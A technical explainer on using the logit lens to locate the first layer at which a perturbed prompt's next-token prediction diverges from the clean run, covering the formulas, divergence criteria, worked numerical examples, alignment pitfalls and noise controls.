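# Using the logit lens to find the first layer where a perturbed prompt's prediction diverges from the clean run

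## What the logit lens reads, and what is compared

The logit lens is a technique for inspecting a language model partway through its computation. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and predicts the next word only after the last one. The logit lens applies the model's final step to its internal state after an earlier layer, so that every layer yields a prediction. Researchers also use it to compare a prompt with a slightly altered copy. Each prompt gives a series of predictions, one per layer, and the earliest layer at which the two series differ is the first divergence layer. This layer is an estimate of how deep in the network the alteration begins to affect the prediction.

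### How a transformer arrives at a prediction

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Each model has its own way of splitting text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for teaching non-experts how such models work internally. The set of possible tokens is the model's vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model on which much of this research began, has 50,257 of them.

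The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers known as its embedding. In the version of GPT-2 with 1,558 million parameters the vector has 1,600 entries. Each of the 48 layers then computes another vector of the same length for every token position and adds it to what is already there. The running total at a position is the residual stream. If $h_0$ is the embedding and $h_\ell$ the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then

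$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the two parts of layer $k$, its attention module and its multilayer perceptron (MLP). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever a layer adds remains in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

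Each layer has an attention module and an MLP. The MLP is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately, so information passes between positions only through attention. At each position, the attention module assigns weights only to that position and earlier ones, forms a weighted sum of vectors computed from their residual streams, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

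The model's computation can be laid out as a grid, with tokens from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Changing one cell can affect only the cells directly above it and those above and to the right. How many layers the change takes to reach later tokens depends on when attention moves it there. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer Google model, prompted to name the capital of Russia. The researchers replaced the vector at the "Russia" token with the corresponding vector from a prompt about Japan. When they did this at any layer up to 21, the model answered "Tokyo". From layer 22 onwards it still answered "Moscow", because the later tokens' vectors already contained the information needed from the country's name. A change to one word can therefore stay in its own column for most of the network's layers before it affects the end of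 the prompt.

After the last layer, $L$, the model turns the residual stream into a prediction in three steps. The final normalisation brings the vector to a standard scale. In the common variant called LayerNorm, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, define it, this means subtracting the mean of the entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and then multiplying by a learned vector $\gamma$ and adding another, $\beta$. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and many later models use, leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Next, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the normalised vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Finally the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

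$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\big), \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

The token with the highest score is the top-1 token. The model performs this calculation at every position, so it predicts the next token after each token in the prompt. To generate text, the model uses only the prediction at the last position. It picks a token from that prediction, appends it to the input and runs again.

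### The logit lens and its first results

In a 2020 blog post, the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, asked what happens when one decodes the vectors from the middle of the network as if they were final. The residual stream has the same length at every layer, so nothing prevents it:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The formula includes the normalisation because training fits $W_U$ to normalised vectors, as *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) states explicitly. Equivalently, the logit lens gives the output the model would produce if all the remaining layers added zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The reading at the last layer is therefore the model's actual prediction. A reading at any earlier layer is what the model would predict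 if it stopped there, which it was not trained to do.

In GPT-2, these readings often made sense. nostalgebraist ran the 48-layer model on part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract and printed the top-1 token at roughly every second layer. Some of the earliest layers gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech or register, and then better ones, though not every position went through all of these phases. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first gave "oreceptor", which would complete "autoreceptor", and later the correct "oregressive". The readings converge on the model's own output, whether or not it is correct. After "model with 175", for example, an intermediate layer gave "million" and the model's final prediction was a comma, while the true next word was "billion".

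The top-1 token is a coarse summary, and nostalgebraist also tracked the rank of the model's final prediction at each layer. By the middle of the network, that token usually ranked near the top, even when another token was still ahead of it.

After the first layer, the decoded distribution already resembled the final output more than the input token the model had just read, so the change from input to prediction looked abrupt rather than gradual. Readers of the post then suggested measuring the distance from the input as well. By that measure the jump was much smaller, and input tokens often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of some 50,000, which is low for a prediction but far better than chance.

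Nostalgebraist attributes the method's success to two features of transformers. The method was not guaranteed to work, because a network could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at each layer, undo the rotation later, and still compute exactly the same function. $W_U$ would then produce gibberish at every layer except the last.

Residual connections make this unlikely. Each layer adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so a layer that adds nothing leaves the vector unchanged, and the meaning of each direction tends to persist from layer to layer. Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, also makes it unlikely because it favours many small changes over one large one. A change of size 1 in a single layer adds 1 to the penalty, while four changes of size ¼ add 4 × 1/16, or ¼ in total. The penalty therefore encourages the model to spread the work over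 its layers and approach its answer gradually.

This is a plausibility argument, and nostalgebraist noted that it fits badly with how abruptly the input disappears. It describes a tendency that may not hold in a particular model. Belrose and colleagues later found several models on which the lens fails to produce plausible predictions.

### What the lens can miss

One of nostalgebraist's examples is directly relevant to identifying the layer at which something happens in a model. In the text, one sentence used the phrase "when people say plasma" and the next sentence repeated it. At the second "say", GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but that token became top-1 only in the very last layers and ranked poorly before then. One might expect it to appear in an early layer, since a reader needs only to notice the repetition.

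To copy the word, the model must have had it available somewhere. The word may have stayed in the column of the first "plasma", where the lens showed it unusually well preserved, until attention moved it to the final position in a late layer. Or it may have reached the final position earlier, in a form that $W_U$ does not translate into the word. The readings at the final position look the same in both cases. So when a token first becomes readable there, the information may have just arrived, or it may have arrived many layers earlier.

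nostalgebraist drew the general conclusion in the original post: the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it". The opposite error is possible too. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, stress that the logit lens is correlational. A decoded token is at most information that one can recover from the vector, and the later layers may make no use of it. Lincroft and colleagues add that later layers may simply overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

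### Two runs and a readout position

Finding a divergence layer requires comparing two prompts. For example, in *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) took school-level mathematics problems and rewrote details that should make no difference. They changed the characters' names in some problems and the format of a number in others, so that "$5" became "5 dollars".

The clean run is the model's computation on the original prompt. The perturbed run is its computation on the altered copy, which is ordinary text that differs from the original in a known place. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used similar terms in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, where they compared a "clean run" with a "corrupted run", but they produced the corrupted run by adding random noise to the embeddings of certain tokens, without changing the text.

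The readout position is the token position where one decodes and compares the two runs. It has to lie at or after the edit, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so everything before the edit is identical in both runs. Han and colleagues read at the position of the answer token. The last token of the prompt is another natural choice, because the whole prompt can influence it and the model predicts the next token from that position. If the edit changes the number of tokens, the readout position has a different index in each run but the same role.

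Suppose a prompt asks what three notebooks cost at $5 each and requests the number alone. The copy has "5 dollars" in place of "$5". With invented readings for a 32-layer model, the comparison at the last token of the prompt might look like this:

| After layer | Clean run, top-1 token | Perturbed run, top-1 token |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | the | the |
| 14 | a | a |
| 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 24 | 15 | 5 |
| 28 | 15 | 8 |
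| 32 (output) | 15 | 8 |

Han and colleagues call a pair of problems a flip when the model answers the original correctly and the altered copy incorrectly. In their notation, this means $f(q) = a^*$ and $f(q') \neq a^*$, where $q$ is the original problem, $q'$ the altered one, $f$ the model's answer and $a^*$ the correct answer. A pair is not a flip if the edit turns a wrong answer into a right one, or if the two answers are different but both wrong. The definition also refers only to final answers, so the decoded predictions of the two runs can diverge at an intermediate layer without a flip.

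The goal is to find the first layer where the edit changes the top-1 prediction. In the table, that is layer 24 or an omitted layer between 20 and 24. The edit changes the vectors at the edited price earlier, from the embedding onwards. The vectors at the readout position differ as soon as attention has carried over some information about the edit, which may happen many layers before the top-1 token changes.

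Han and colleagues use depth to diagnose where in the model a wrong answer arises. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) observe that people increasingly rely on layer-by-layer diagnostics to decide where to intervene, for instance where to attach a small trainable module that repairs the fault. Depth also matters for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) used logit lens readings to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts, and found the signal strongest in the intermediate layers and weaker at the last layer.

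## How the first divergence layer is computed

Finding the first divergence layer requires running the model once on the clean prompt and once on the perturbed prompt, with no training. Most of the steps are the same across studies, but researchers disagree about what should count as a divergence, and that choice can shift the reported result by several layers.

### The procedure

1. Build the pair, an original prompt $x$ and its altered copy $x'$, and record the model's final answer to each.
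2. Align the tokens. Choose the readout position, $r$ in the clean run and $r'$ in the perturbed run. If the edit leaves the number of tokens unchanged, $r = r'$.
3. Run the model on both prompts and save the residual vectors after every layer, $h_\ell$ at $r$ and $h'_\ell$ at $r'$, for $\ell = 1, \dots, L$.
4. Decode both series with the logit lens: $p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell))$ for the clean run, and $p'_\ell$ from $h'_\ell$ in the same way.
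5. Check that $p_L$ and $p'_L$ equal the probabilities that the model itself outputs.
6. Compare $p_\ell$ with $p'_\ell$ at each layer, using a criterion fixed in advance.
7. Report the earliest layer that meets the criterion, or "none" if no layer does.

The check in step 5 catches normalisation mistakes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied prompts that ask a question and forbid the obvious answer, which the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often gives anyway. Its first version normalised the last layer's vector twice. This can happen when software returns the vector already normalised and the lens code normalises it again, so the learned weights $\gamma$ multiply each entry a second time. The corrected version normalises once and confirms for every prompt that the last reading reproduces the model's output.

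Leaving the normalisation out is also a mistake. Han and colleagues give the lens formula without it, and *Layer of Truth* (2025), a study of models trained on false statements, treats it as optional. RMSNorm divides every entry by the same positive number, which does not affect the ranking of the tokens. But it also multiplies each entry by its own weight in $\gamma$, which can change the top-ranked token. Step 5 may not reveal the omission, because if the software normalises only the last vector it returns, the last reading will be correct and all the earlier ones wrong. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, avoids both errors by normalising a vector only if it has not already passed through a normalisation layer.

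### What counts as a difference

The simplest criterion compares the top-1 tokens. Write $c_\ell$ and $c'_\ell$ for those of $p_\ell$ and $p'_\ell$. The first divergence layer, as Han and colleagues define it, is

$$\ell_{\text{first}} = \min\{\ell : c_\ell \neq c'_\ell\}.$$

Any mismatch counts, including one between two tokens that have nothing to do with the answer, and it counts even if the runs agree again one layer later. The sustained divergence layer excludes such temporary mismatches:

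$$\ell_{\text{sus}} = \min\{\ell : c_k \neq c'_k \text{ for every } k \geq \ell\}.$$

The sustained divergence layer is found by working backwards from the last layer until the two runs' top-1 tokens agree, then taking the layer just after that one. It can never come before the first divergence layer. Stable pairs, whose final predictions are the same, have no sustained divergence layer, so this criterion can't be used to compare their average layer with that of flips. Stable pairs often do have a first divergence layer.

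Top-1 tokens ignore everything below first place. Another approach measures how far apart the two whole distributions are and applies a threshold. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{p'(v)}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. KL is zero when the distributions are equal, but it depends on which run comes first, and it has no upper limit. If a token has probability 0.5 in one run and one in a million in the other, that token alone contributes $0.5 \ln 500{,}000$, or about 6.6 nats. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each distribution with their average $m = \tfrac12(p + p')$ instead:

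$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, p') = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p' \,\|\, m).$$

Swapping the clean and perturbed runs does not change the JSD. Since $m(v)$ is at least half of $p(v)$, no logarithm in the sum can exceed $\ln 2$, so the JSD cannot exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared film recommendations after dialogues with and without hints about the user's race, gender or age. They chose the JSD because the first token of a film title could be likely in one run and almost impossible in the other, which makes KL very large. In the strongly divergent cases they inspected, 20 tokens accounted for over 90% of the JSD, out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000. They measured the JSD on the model's final output and used it to rank layers by the effect of an intervention.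 Replacing the JSD with a symmetric form of KL or with total variation distance left seven to nine of the top ten layers in place. The choice of measure may therefore matter little for ranking layers, but these results don't show where to set a threshold.

Han and colleagues also compute the JSD between logit lens readings at each layer. To get a single layer from such a series, one picks a threshold $\tau$, which has no natural value, and reports the first layer where the JSD exceeds it.

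When the possible answers are known, one can restrict the comparison to them. *Layer of Truth* uses the difference between the logits of a correct and an incorrect answer:

$$d_\ell = z_\ell(\text{correct}) - z_\ell(\text{incorrect}) = \ln \frac{p_\ell(\text{correct})}{p_\ell(\text{incorrect})}.$$

The two expressions are equal because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum. That study applied the score to two versions of a model on one prompt, but the same formula works for one model on two prompts.

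For multiple-choice questions, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, rescale the logits of the four options so that the lowest scores 0 and the highest 1:

$$\mathrm{DS}_\ell(x) = \frac{z_\ell(x) - \min_y z_\ell(y)}{\max_y z_\ell(y) - \min_y z_\ell(y) + \epsilon}, \qquad x, y \in \{A, B, C, D\},$$

where $\epsilon = 10^{-9}$ prevents division by zero. This makes layers with very different logit scales comparable, but it discards the size of the preference. Logits of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 give practically the same four scores as logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Scores restricted to candidates can also suggest a decision where there is none, because an option may be well ahead of its rivals while all of them have negligible probability in the full vocabulary.

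The half-gap rule comes from Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, who gave models worked examples with correct or incorrect labels and tracked the accuracy of each layer's predictions. If $s_\ell$ and $s'_\ell$ are the scores of the two runs and $g_\ell = s_\ell - s'_\ell$ is the gap, then

$$\ell_{\text{half}} = \min\{\ell : g_\ell / g_L \geq \tfrac12\}.$$

The rule needs no absolute threshold because it is scaled to the final gap. Halawi and colleagues applied it to accuracy over whole datasets, with 1,000 sampled prompts per model and dataset, so chance differences in single prompts largely averaged out. They also corrected for a model's general preference for certain labels. In a two-way task, for instance, they counted a prediction as correct if the right label's probability was above that label's median over the dataset. One can apply the rule to a single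 pair by using the probability of the correct answer as the score, but this loses the benefit of averaging. The rule also becomes meaningless if the two runs end close together. With a final gap of 0.01, a difference of 0.005 at any layer would satisfy it.

### A six-layer example

Suppose a prompt asks a six-layer model for the capital of France, and the altered copy adds the user's remark that the answer must be Lyon. The numbers are invented. The last column gives the JSD after merging the vocabulary into two outcomes, "Paris" and everything else.

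| Layer | Clean top-1 | Perturbed top-1 | P(Paris), clean | P(Paris), perturbed | Gap | JSD (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | of | the | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | the | the | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Paris | Paris | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.0013 |
| 4 | Paris | Paris | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.0113 |
| 5 | Paris | Lyon | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.105 |
| 6 | Paris | Lyon | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.368 |

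The first top-1 mismatch is at layer 1, where the top token is "of" in one run and "the" in the other. The runs then agree from layer 2 to layer 4 and differ at layers 5 and 6, so the sustained divergence layer is 5. The final gap in the probability of "Paris" is $0.90 - 0.10 = 0.80$, so the half-gap threshold is 0.40. The gap is still 0.15 at layer 4 and reaches 0.45 at layer 5, so the half-gap rule also gives layer 5.

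With a JSD threshold of 0.01 nats, the answer is layer 4. There the average distribution is 0.525 for "Paris" and 0.475 for everything else, and

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_4 \,\|\, m) = 0.60 \ln\tfrac{0.60}{0.525} + 0.40 \ln\tfrac{0.40}{0.475} = 0.0801 - 0.0687 = 0.0114,$$
$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p'_4 \,\|\, m) = 0.45 \ln\tfrac{0.45}{0.525} + 0.55 \ln\tfrac{0.55}{0.475} = -0.0694 + 0.0806 = 0.0113.$$

The mean of the two is 0.0113. The same calculation at layer 3 gives 0.0013. A threshold of 0.001 would move the first divergence layer to 3, a threshold of 0.1 would move it to 5, and a threshold of 0.2 would move it to 6.

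Merging tokens can lower the JSD but never raise it. At layer 1, the two-way split gives a JSD of zero even though the top-1 tokens differ, because "of" and "the" both fall under "everything else". The JSD over the full vocabulary would be above zero at that layer, so layer 1 would count as divergent if the threshold were low enough.

A score that compares only "Paris" and "Lyon" also requires the probability of "Lyon". Suppose the perturbed run gives "Lyon" probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.85 at layers 4 to 6. The log ratio of "Paris" to "Lyon" is then $\ln(0.45/0.30) = 0.41$ at layer 4, $-0.51$ at layer 5 and $-2.14$ at layer 6. If "Paris" is ahead at all earlier layers and throughout the clean run, the two runs first favor different tokens at layer 5.

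Each answer is correct under its own definition. The remark has noticeably shifted the probabilities by layer 4 and permanently changed the leading answer by layer 5. The mismatch at layer 1 involves two function words and is probably unrelated to the answer, as early mismatches often are.

Real models show similar gaps between criteria. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues place the turning point of their candidate score at about layer 19, while the KL divergence between the same two kinds of prompt peaks at about layer 23. They interpret the delay as two stages, a shift in preference followed by a deeper change in representation. However, part of the delay could come from the measures, because a turning point normally comes before a peak. Also, if the four answer letters have little probability at layer 19, their order can reverse with almost no effect on a KL divergence computed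 over the full vocabulary.

### Tokens, answers and layer numbers

Many edits change the number of tokens. Han and colleagues' change from "$5" to "5 dollars" may change it, and adding a remark always does. Lincroft and colleagues note that one can read the lens at any position, but the last token of the prompt is the easiest to align because it exists in both runs and usually comes from the same fixed ending. Yan and colleagues intervene only at that position because their dialogues can differ in length. To compare other positions that come after the edit, one can count back from the end of each prompt. Tokens inside the edit may have no counterpart, and leaving them out is better than pairing them arbitrarily.

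Even with aligned tokens, the two runs may be starting answers that are worded differently. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, using several prompt formats. The lens readings separated at layer 25 of 32. In a format that led to the right answer, the top-1 token at that layer was "9", the start of "9.8". In a format that led to the wrong answer, it was "both", which Sandoval takes as a sign of continuing uncertainty. But "both" could also begin a sentence that names the larger number later, so the mismatch may reflect a difference in wording as well as in the answer. Ending both prompts with the same opening words for the answer, such as "The larger number is", would make the next tokens more comparable.

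Answers of several tokens cause a related difficulty because the lens scores one token at a time. Most studies use the answer's first token, which fails when two answers start with the same token. For example, if a model splits numbers into digits, 15 and 18 both start with "1", so the comparison has to move to the next position, with "1" already supplied to both runs. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which examines models that give in to a majority, scores a name by the first token of each of its content words and takes the best rank among them. It discards any token that two competing names share. Rana also used the first token, then repeated the analysis on the 1,071 of 2,500 prompts whose target word was a single token in its preferred spelling, and the main results held.

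Two runs can have different top-1 tokens and still agree on the answer, because "Paris" with a leading space, without one, or in capitals can be separate entries in the vocabulary. When measuring how likely a word is in the model's output, Rana adds up the probabilities of all such variants and requires that the word end there, so that "Parisian" does not count as "Paris". For lens readings, one can merge the variants in a similar way before comparing the two runs.

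Sometimes no single token captures the behaviour in question. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) compares cases in which a model's written reasoning is faithful or unfaithful. The average logit gap between the two groups was only 0.017 at the second-to-last layer, and the curves over the layers looked the same. The study then used probes (classifiers trained on the internal vectors) that covered several tokens. A lens comparison may therefore show no divergence because it was run on the wrong token.

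Some papers number layers from 1 and others from 0, so "layer 10" can mean the state after ten layers or after eleven. Rana counts from 0, so layers 22 to 27 are the last six of 28. Software often stores the embedding as item 0 of its list of states, which can also cause off-by-one errors. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* decodes the residual stream twice per layer, before the attention module and again before the MLP, which narrows a change down to one of the two modules.

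Comparing first divergence layers across models of different depth requires a common scale. Layer 16 is halfway through Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which have 32 layers each, but 57% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28. Dividing the layer number, counted from 1, by the total number of layers gives a relative depth. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026), which covers models from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-32B, instead groups layers into early, middle and late. Both methods treat layers at similar relative depths as equivalent, although training does not ensure that they do the same work in different models.

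### Depth and time

The first divergence layer is located within the computation of a single token. Two runs can also diverge across the text they generate, and Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, call the position of the first differing token the "first divergence step". They ran the same prompts in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, which round differently. Outside the Qwen family, the median first divergence step was 34 to 50 tokens into the answer.

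After that step, the runs differ in their recent text as well as in the original edit. In a test with TinyLlama, a small 22-layer model, 24 of the 59 diverging pairs ended with answers of different lengths. The average difference was 34 tokens and the largest was 236, so a given token in one answer may have no counterpart in the other. A lens reading at this point could show a divergence at an early layer simply because the recent words differ.

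A change in the text does not always change the outcome, though. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, had five copies of a model discuss a health-financing policy for 20 rounds and perturbed the internal state at single tokens. They followed 15 selected cases in which the perturbation changed the text at a point where the top two tokens were nearly tied. The text continued to differ in all 15, but the group's final decision changed in only three.

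One solution is to compare the runs before their texts diverge. Du and colleagues give both runs the prompt and the tokens generated before the first divergence step, then decode the layers at that position. This shows how the first difference in the text arises, but these positions are not typical, because the procedure selects only those where the outputs differed.

The alternative, known as teacher forcing, is to feed both runs the same continuation, regardless of what each would have generated. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai use it to measure how close the top two tokens are at a chosen point in the original text. In a paired-prompt comparison, one could append the clean run's answer to both prompts and compare the layers at every token of that answer. The edit is then the only difference between the inputs. However, this removes any effect the edit would have had on the answer through the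 model's own wording.

This matters most when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Han and colleagues have the model write a solution first, then take their readings at the answer token. They acknowledge that an edit's effects may also appear at earlier steps of the reasoning. If the model's solutions to the clean and perturbed prompts differ, the layer measured at the answer token may be where the model picks up a mistake it has already written, rather than where the edit caused that mistake.

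### Controls

Repeating the clean run shows how much difference arises without any edit. Before perturbing anything, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai reran each of the model's calls unchanged and went ahead only if every token matched. All 1,280 checks in their main experiment passed. Du and colleagues also got bit-for-bit identical outputs when they repeated a run in the same number format with the same settings. Under these conditions, a repeated clean run has no divergence layer by any criterion, so finding one means something in the set-up is wrong.

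Small changes in the settings can change the predictions. Rana evaluated each of 250 prompts in different batches, alongside different prompts each time. Next-token probabilities differed by a median of 0.003, but by more than 0.04 for a tenth of the prompts and by 0.18 in the worst case. A change from 0.41 to 0.59 corresponds to a JSD of 0.016 nats, which is above the threshold in the example above.

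Rounding also affects lens readings. At the layers Du and colleagues report, excluding the last, the top-1 tokens in BF16 and FP16 agreed for 93% to 100% of the prompts whose outputs later diverged. Rounding alone therefore produced a mismatch in up to 7% of these prompts at some layers, and the first-mismatch criterion uses the earliest mismatch at any layer. Rounding can also change final answers. On 100 school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved nine only in BF16 and ten only in FP16. Someone who ran the original prompts in one format and the altered ones in the other would count some of these differences as flips.

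Both runs should use the same hardware, number format and batch size, and the model should always choose the most probable token instead of sampling. Prompts of different lengths are best run one at a time, because batching them requires padding the shorter one. If the clean and perturbed prompts are run in different batches, the clean run and its repeat should be too, or the noise estimate will be too low.

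The other baseline comes from harmless edits. Almost any change to a prompt alters the residual vectors, and adding words also shifts the positions of all later tokens. Yan and colleagues paired each dialogue containing demographic hints with one on the same topics that used identity-neutral phrases instead, to separate the effect of the hints from the effect of having a conversation. For the prompt about France, a suitable control would replace the remark about Lyon with an irrelevant one of the same length, such as a comment on the weather. If the weather comment also produces a mismatch at layer 1, then a mismatch there is not evidence of the wrong answer's effect.

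Rana's study shows how misleading a result can be without such a baseline. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to the phrase "Do not" in 90% of the cases where it used the word, but it also did so in 93% of the cases where it obeyed, so this pattern doesn't explain the failures.

The same edits can also provide the missing threshold for the JSD. One records the JSD values that harmless edits produce at each layer and counts a divergence only when the edit of interest has a JSD above, say, 95% of the values at that layer. The threshold is set separately for each layer because the same JSD may be ordinary at one layer and rare at another. With many layers, some harmless edits will still exceed the threshold somewhere by chance, so the share that do so at one or more layers should be reported with the main result.

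## What follows from the arithmetic of the readout

Controls show whether a mismatch between two runs exceeds the noise. The logit lens formula partly determines what a genuine mismatch can mean, and researchers can work out its implications before running any experiment.

### What the lens leaves out

Write $f_k = a_k + m_k$ for everything layer $k$ adds to the residual stream. The final vector is then the vector after layer $\ell$ plus all later additions, so the model's output logits, in the form Belrose and colleagues give, are

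$$z_L = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} f_k\Big), \qquad \text{while the lens computes} \qquad z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell).$$

The lens replaces the whole sum with zero. For a clean and a perturbed run, the final difference is

$$h'_L - h_L = (h'_\ell - h_\ell) + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (f'_k - f_k).$$

A comparison at layer $\ell$ depends only on $h_\ell$ and $h'_\ell$. Later layers may enlarge the difference between those vectors, cancel it or turn it into one that favours other tokens.

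Replacing the later layers' contribution with zero is also somewhat arbitrary. Belrose and colleagues point out that the average contribution may not be zero, and that the network may come to rely on this average as a constant. Leaving out a constant does not affect the difference between two runs, but it can affect which token ranks first. For example, ignoring normalisation, the logits of "Paris" and "Lyon" at layer 10 might be 1.0 and 0.8 in the clean run, and 0.7 and 0.9 in the perturbed run. The lens would show a mismatch, but if the later layers always add 2 to the logit of "Paris", both runs will predict "Paris". The next section covers how large this error is in real models.

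The derivation assumes a pre-LN transformer, in which each layer normalises a copy of the residual stream without normalising the stream itself. Most current language models are pre-LN. Post-LN models normalise the stream after every addition. An intermediate vector in such a model still has to go through several normalisations, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains for a chess-playing network, so applying only the last one is not enough.

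### When the top-1 token changes

Let $x = \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$ and $x' = \mathrm{Norm}(h'_\ell)$, and let $u_v$ be the row of $W_U$ for token $v$, so that the token's logit is $u_v \cdot x$. If $a$ is the clean run's top-1 token and $b$ is a rival, the clean margin is $(u_a - u_b)\cdot x$. The rival overtakes $a$ in the perturbed run when

$$-(u_a - u_b)\cdot(x' - x) \;>\; (u_a - u_b)\cdot x.$$

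For $b$ to overtake $a$, the edit must reduce $a$'s lead over $b$ by more than the size of that lead in the clean run. The top-1 token changes if this happens for at least one rival, which need not be the clean run's second choice.

Whether an edit changes the top-1 token depends on the clean run's lead as well as the edit's effect. Suppose an edit lowers the lead by 0.5 at every layer, and the clean run's lead is 0.3 at layer 5, 0.9 at layer 10 and 4 at layer 20. Of these layers, only layer 5 shows a mismatch. At layer 20, even an effect seven times as strong would leave the top-1 token unchanged. The first divergence layer therefore tends to fall where the clean run's lead is small, even if the edit's effect is no larger there than elsewhere. A prompt with a small lead at every layer will tend to have an early first divergence layer, and its final answer will also be easier to change. This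 could produce an association between early divergence and wrong answers even if the edit doesn't act any earlier on those prompts.

Rounding errors give a clean test of the condition because they affect every prompt. In the comparison of number formats by Du and colleagues, the margin distinguished the cases where the token changed, but the error accumulated over TinyLlama's layers did not. The median margin was about 0.00001 in the 59 cases where the outputs diverged, 30 of which were exact ties, and about 5.9 in matched cases where they agreed. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), a study of the rounding differences that arise when a model checks several drafted tokens in one pass, likewise found that outputs diverged more often on datasets where more positions had a margin of 0.25 or less. Both results concern final outputs, but the same inequality applies to a lens reading.

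Distance measures respond differently. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, explains that a small change in the logits shifts the margin in proportion to its size, while the KL divergence grows with its square. The same holds for the JSD, which for a small logit change $\Delta z$ is approximately

$$\mathrm{JSD} \approx \tfrac18 \mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z).$$

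Halving the edit's effect halves the shift in the margin but cuts the JSD to a quarter. A weak effect can therefore change the top-1 token when the top two tokens are nearly tied, even though the JSD stays below any reasonable threshold. A strong effect can produce a clearly visible JSD without changing the top-1 token if the margin is large.

Felicio tested 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The share of tokens that changed was close to the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), with a median ratio of 1.05. This may not hold for edited prompts, because compression lowered the margins about as often as it raised them, whereas a remark that the answer is Lyon presumably pushes them mostly one way.

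The top two tokens can tie exactly in BF16, which rounds logits to steps of 0.0625 to 0.25. Felicio found such ties at a median of 1.16% of positions, and at up to 6.21% for some combinations of model and text. Software breaks these ties by an arbitrary rule. Computing the lens logits in 32-bit precision, as Felicio did to analyze margins, avoids most ties.

### What the final normalisation changes

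For RMSNorm, the decoded logit of token $v$ is

$$z_v = \frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)} \sum_i W_{v,i}\,\gamma_i\, h_i.$$

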